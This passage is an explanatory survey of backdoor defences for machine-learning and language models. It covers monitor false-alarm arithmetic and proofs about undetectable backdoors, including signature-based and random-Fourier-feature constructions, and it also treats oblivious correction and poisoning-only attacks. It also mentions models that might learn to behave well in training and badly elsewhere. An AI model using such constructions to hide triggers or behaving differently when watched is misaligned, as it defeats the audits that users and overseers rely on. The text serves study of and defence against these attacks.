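Suppose a monitor catches 85% of triggered prompts and flags only 0.1% of clean ones, a far lower false-positive rate than the drift study could establish. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, then for every million prompts the monitor will catch an average of 0.85 triggered ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

In general, if $p$ is the share of prompts with the trigger, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

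$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

Here, 0.085% of alarms are real, or about one in 1,200. Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every triggered prompt would raise 1,000 false alarms for each one it caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.000085%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate was that low, a defender would have to run it on about 3.5 million clean prompts without a false alarm.

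The same problem makes an AUROC less useful to a defender. At 99.3%, a triggered prompt nearly always ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, but thousands of a million clean prompts could still rank above it.

During an attack, by contrast, 1% of prompts might contain the trigger. The same monitor would then catch 8,500 triggered prompts per million prompts and raise 990 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms would be real. A sudden rise in alarms may therefore be worth investigating even when most individual alarms are not.

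How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. If a person must read each flagged conversation for a minute, 1,000 false alarms take nearly 17 hours. CleanGen's false alarms matter much less, because each one only replaces a token with one from another model, and this happens to fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to ordinary prompts. A defender could also send flagged prompts to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about one false alarm and 0.72 correct alarms would remain per million prompts. But both monitors would probably make errors on many of the same unusual prompts.

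A confirmed alarm gives the defender a prompt that sets off the backdoor. They can delete parts of the prompt, or change its length, to find out which feature is the trigger. They can then use a repair that requires knowing the trigger, such as OSFT.

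## What can be proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Many of the defences above failed against an attacker who knew about them and designed a backdoor to evade them. Experiments cover only the methods that someone has tried, so they can't show whether a better defence would have worked. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved more general results. Some hold for every possible attacker, or for every efficient defence, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Each result depends on conditions that a real model may not meet.

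### A trigger that only the attacker can write

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. For a fee, the company secretly tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes before using it.

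The company can hide this backdoor with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key lets its owner compute a signature $\sigma$ for any message $m$, and the public key lets anyone check that signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The company treats the minor details of each application as $\sigma$ and the rest as $m$, and adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier $h$:

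$$\tilde h(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ contains a valid signature, so an efficient way to find one could also be used to forge signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in this way, and that no efficient test based on queries can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

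The trigger here is a rule that requires a different signature for each application. A defender who catches one triggered application can block it but can't use it to make another.

This result means that no form of adversarial training on inputs can find the trigger efficiently. It doesn't rule out a search over activations, because somewhere in the network a signal must indicate that the signature is valid, and a perturbation could switch that signal on without a signature.

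Goldwasser and colleagues also do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network. A defender who found it could delete it, or run the same check on every input as a monitor. Clean fine-tuning might leave every weight unchanged, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and about the same size, so that its gradient is zero for every loss. But weights that never change during training would be so unusual that the defender should suspect tampering.

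### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The same paper has a separate result for defenders who can see all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, the main one being random Fourier features. These are classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure, except that they choose a secret vector $k$ and draw the $g_i$ so that every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

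To anyone who doesn't know $k$, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random draws. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers also use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that no statistical defence can detect this kind of backdoor unless these lattice problems are easier than assumed. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron.

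Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get $k$. It is also unknown whether the backdoor survives further training.

The proof needs a known random distribution to compare the weights with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a pre-trained model has no such distribution, and that the proof doesn't deal with signals passing through many layers. Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims the stronger guarantee that no algorithm can detect the backdoor, regardless of computing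 power.

Another extension covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls such constructions far from practical.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

A monitor, unlike a scanner, can examine the triggered input itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this is enough. They define a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers that answer 0 or 1:

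1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary classifier $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$, also from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which. They can read the classifier's full description.

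The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, suppose each classifier in $\mathcal F$ answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose $f$ to answer 1 on $x^*$ and $f^*$ to answer 1 on a different input. In both cases, the defender would see a classifier that answers 1 on a random input, together with another input on which it answers 0.

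With unlimited computing time, the best probability of a correct decision is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. It determines how many examples a learner needs. $\Theta$ omits a constant factor.

To reach this probability, the defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect classifier and uses them to predict the answer for the input being checked. Each such set has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender repeats the prediction with new sets and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect classifier's answer.

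In Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch, the probability of a mistake is at most about $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the model class. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the bound is 1.5%. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A large network could plausibly have a VC dimension of a billion. In that case, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about one in 30 billion for the bound to fall below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Like the bound from differential privacy, this bound is of little use at the scale of modern language models.

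The procedure also takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, then an efficient defence exists for small enough $\varepsilon$. The converse is false in general, since some classes are easier to defend than to learn. But no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can win even though the defender has the full description of the model and the trigger. A monitor that reads activations therefore can't be guaranteed to work against every attacker.

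Defending a decision tree takes very little computation when its inputs are uniformly random yes/no values. The tree asks one yes/no question after another until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer, and the defender only needs to count those questions.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$. If the trigger reaches its leaf after $a$ questions in $f$ and $b$ questions in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to those questions. These inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so $a + b$ must be at least 40. A random input needs 20 or more questions in $f$ with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. The trigger was a random input, so $a$ is nearly always below 20, and $b$ is then above 20. An alarm at 20 questions would miss at most 0.1% of triggers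 and have a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model computes its answer. They also show that a simple version, which looks for rare activity in one component at a time, can fail. In one backdoored logical formula, the output is wrong on only one input, but every step receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so this check would find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition.

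They study backdoors because a model might learn by itself to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The proofs don't apply directly to that case, since nothing would make the trigger random. But the developer would have the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks.

### Correcting the answers without finding the backdoor

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to avoid its effects. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method runs the suspect model only on random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the input that matters.

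The idea comes from work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find $37 + 45$, we can pick a random number, say 62, and have the program compute $37 + 62$ and $45 - 62$. The answers are 99 and 83, and adding those with the same program gives 82. At most 45% of such attempts go wrong, so after many repetitions with new random numbers the most common answer is almost certainly right.

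The simplest machine-learning case is a model whose correct answers lie on a straight line. Suppose the correct answer is $3x + 2$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, and the backdoor makes the model answer 100 at $x^* = 4$ instead of 14. The defender picks two random points on the same side of $x^*$, say 6 and 9, and gets 20 and 29. Extending the line back to 4 gives

$$20 + \frac{4 - 6}{9 - 6}\,(29 - 20) = 14.$$

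One of the two points could also be corrupted, so the defender repeats this with 15 independent pairs and takes the median. If 5% of the model's answers are wrong, at most 10% of pairs contain a wrong one. The median can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 pairs are bad, which happens about once in 30,000 times.

With $n$ input variables, the defender picks two points on a line through $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, must be a uniformly random input, so most points lie far from $x^*$. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on $x^*$, only $2^{-100}$ of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. Choosing points evenly along the line would put half of them in that region, where an attacker could corrupt every answer without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

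Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, as a partial defence. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so an attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it by using a larger change.

Extrapolating over a long distance magnifies small errors. For the defender's answer to be within $\delta$ of the linear function, the model must be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the correct answers on most inputs. For example, valuing a house to within \$10,000 from 100 variables requires a suspect model that is accurate to within \$5 almost everywhere. A refined version magnifies errors less, but it needs some clean labelled data and assumes that the noise in the correct labels isn't malicious.

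Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes of problem, all with uniformly distributed inputs:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ variables | Extrapolates from two points | Errors grow roughly in proportion to $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Extrapolates from $d + 1$ points | Errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$ |
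| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no inputs | Queries the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their weights on clean data | Every combination that matters must have a substantial weight |

For a cubic polynomial in 100 variables, $(nd^2)^d$ is 729 million. The third class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Its method produces a complete clean model whose weights come from new data, so the attacker can't influence them.

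The guarantee depends on the model's task, and its only assumption about the attacker's model is a level of accuracy that the defender can check. But if the correct answers have no structure to exploit, the defender can do no better than relearn them from scratch. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) says that for over four decades experts have had to find relations like the one used for addition by hand, and proposes a way to automate the search. It is hard to see what the relation would be for a chatbot, since the answers to random questions about cookery and tax don't determine the right answer to a question about medicine.

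### Backdoors learned only from poisoned data

The signature backdoor requires an attacker who can build the signature check into the model. An attacker who only contributes poisoned examples has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't make the rule for recognising triggers both learnable by the model and infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

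If ordinary training can install a backdoor's rule from labelled examples, then that training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it too. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, ordinary training can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. For the easy rule, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved with more examples. For the rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

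The theorem assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It does not cover an attacker who also tailors the training inputs to a secret key. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, and getting even one was the main difficulty for most of the defences in the earlier sections. The result matters most for broad triggers such as a writing style, where a defender may have collected many triggered prompts after an attack but still not know what they have in common.

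### What a defender can still do

The impossibility proofs concern an attacker who controls training or can build the model directly. They imply that a clean scan can't certify a model whose trainer had the skill and motive to use the constructions in these proofs. This is consistent with the success of practical scanners on backdoors learned from poisoned examples, since the proofs don't show that every backdoor is hidden this well.

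A backdoor that no query can find may still be removable. A defender could train a new model on the suspect model's answers to a large set of prompts. For the signature backdoor, the proof implies that those answers would almost certainly match the clean classifier's, so the new model would not inherit the backdoor. The new model might be less capable, and training it could cost more than the customer can afford, which may be why they outsourced the original training.

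Customers can also control more of the training. The random-features backdoor works only because the attacker chooses the random numbers, so the customer could supply them and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach helps only when the customer already knows how to train the model and only needs to buy computing power.

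These proofs don't rule out using a monitor to block harmful output, but in the loan example a wrongful approval looks like any other approval, so the bank can't recognise it from the output alone. The user of an AI agent can also limit which files it may read, and that limit holds however well the attacker has hidden the trigger.
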